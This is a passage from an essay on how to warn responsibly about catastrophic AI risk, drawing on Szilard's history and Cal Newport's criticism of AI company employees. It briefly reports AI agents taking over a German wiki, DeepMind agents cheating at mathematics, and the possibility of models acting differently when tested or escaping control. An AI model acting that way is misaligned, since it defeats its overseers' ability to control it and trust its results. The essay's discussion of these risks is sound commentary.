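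Michael I. Jordan's worry about how such talk affects young people isn't trivial, and it also belongs in the calculation. Suppose a warning has a one in 10,000 chance of averting a 1% risk to 8 billion people. It saves 8,000 lives in expectation, or 320,000 years of life if each person would have lived another 40 years. If the warning frightens 10 million people enough to make a year of their lives 1% worse, the loss is equivalent to 100,000 years, and the warning is still worth giving. If it frightens 100 million people that much, the loss is a million years, which is more than the warning saves. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a person with little chance of influencing anyone should hesitate before terrifying a large audience.

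A warning can also speed up what it warns against, as Szilard's did. In the summer of 1939 he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign, and by October Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium. The United States eventually built the bomb, and Germany never came close to building one. In a recording held by the American Institute of Physics, Szilard recalls shaking Fermi's hand on the day Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction, and saying it would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind". He still thought they'd had no choice, because Germany had the knowledge and the people to build a bomb first.

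Szilard warned that a weapon was possible and that an enemy might get it, which is a reason to hurry. Someone who believes that nobody can control superintelligence has no such reason, since winning the race wouldn't help. But listeners can accept the part about power and ignore the part about control, as some founders of AI companies arguably did. The objection that warnings encourage a race was much stronger in 2014 than it is now, because the companies already know how valuable the technology could be.

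### Can people warn while they build?

The day after Jacob Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Cal Newport criticized the colleagues who had agreed with Coxon but stayed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that people who believe they are building something that could kill everyone should stop building it. Newport does not share that belief, because he doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent, but he thinks they can do enormous harm without superintelligence.

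Newport wants companies to stop developing one type of system, agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safeguards. He says this would cost Anthropic and OpenAI almost nothing, since customers mostly want other things. He also notes that OpenAI found no high-severity incidents in tens of millions of records of ordinary coding agents.

Newport's description fits the Hugging Face attack, but the danger is probably not so easy to separate from the rest of the business. The agents that took over a German wiki were supposed to be looking things up, and the Google DeepMind agents that cheated were doing mathematics. Companies also test models without the usual safeguards to find out how dangerous the models are. If companies stopped these tests, they would know less about the models they sell. Newport would have a better case if he demanded that they always monitor such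 tests and run them in secure isolation.

His moral argument doesn't depend on these details. People inside the companies usually reply that less careful people would build the technology anyway. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a careful company in the race and 12% without it, the company should stay. But if its presence makes everyone else hurry, and the chance without it would be 8%, it should leave. Nobody can measure these numbers, and the people estimating them will become very rich if they decide that the company should stay. Even if they are right, they are risking the lives of people who have not agreed to it.

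That makes Newport's objection serious, but it is an objection to building AI, not to warning about it. A doctor who smokes can still be right about cigarettes, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is more credible because he works there. Employees who warn about AI but stay should be able to say what they change by staying and what would make them leave. A company that warns about AI while building it should support binding rules that apply to itself, because its excuse for continuing is that it can't stop alone.

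### What a responsible warning contains

Someone giving a responsible warning explains how the harm would happen, so that others can look for weak steps in the argument. They name the outcome, since extinction, disempowerment and a week without electricity call for different responses. They also give a time span and a probability, or at least admit that they can't. The 2023 statement on extinction named an outcome but gave no mechanism, time span or probability, which made it easy to sign but hard to test. Paul Christiano's forecast of November 2026 is much better, because it describes a mechanism and gives a one in three chance of sufficiently powerful AI within a year.

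People who warn should also disclose their interests, as should their critics. For those who warn, these include shares and salaries, but also less obvious interests such as research grants, book sales and a reputation that depends on the danger being real.

They should then take the warning to someone who can act on it. Clarke proposes a National Warning Office in the White House to look for disasters that no other part of government is working on. Britain's AI Security Institute already does some of this for AI. A researcher with evidence of a dangerous flaw can often achieve more by reporting it there than by writing a frightening post on social media.

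Finally, people who warn should say what evidence would make them less worried. For AI, one example would be several generations of increasingly capable models that behaved equally well whether or not they suspected they were being tested. Another would be a long record of people quickly regaining control of AI agents that escaped. Someone who would be just as alarmed after seeing both is no longer responding to evidence.

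Szilard responded to evidence. He had been thinking about chain reactions for years and had applied for a patent on the idea, but he couldn't find an element that would sustain one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Five weeks later, after hearing about fission, he sent a telegram telling them to ignore the letter.
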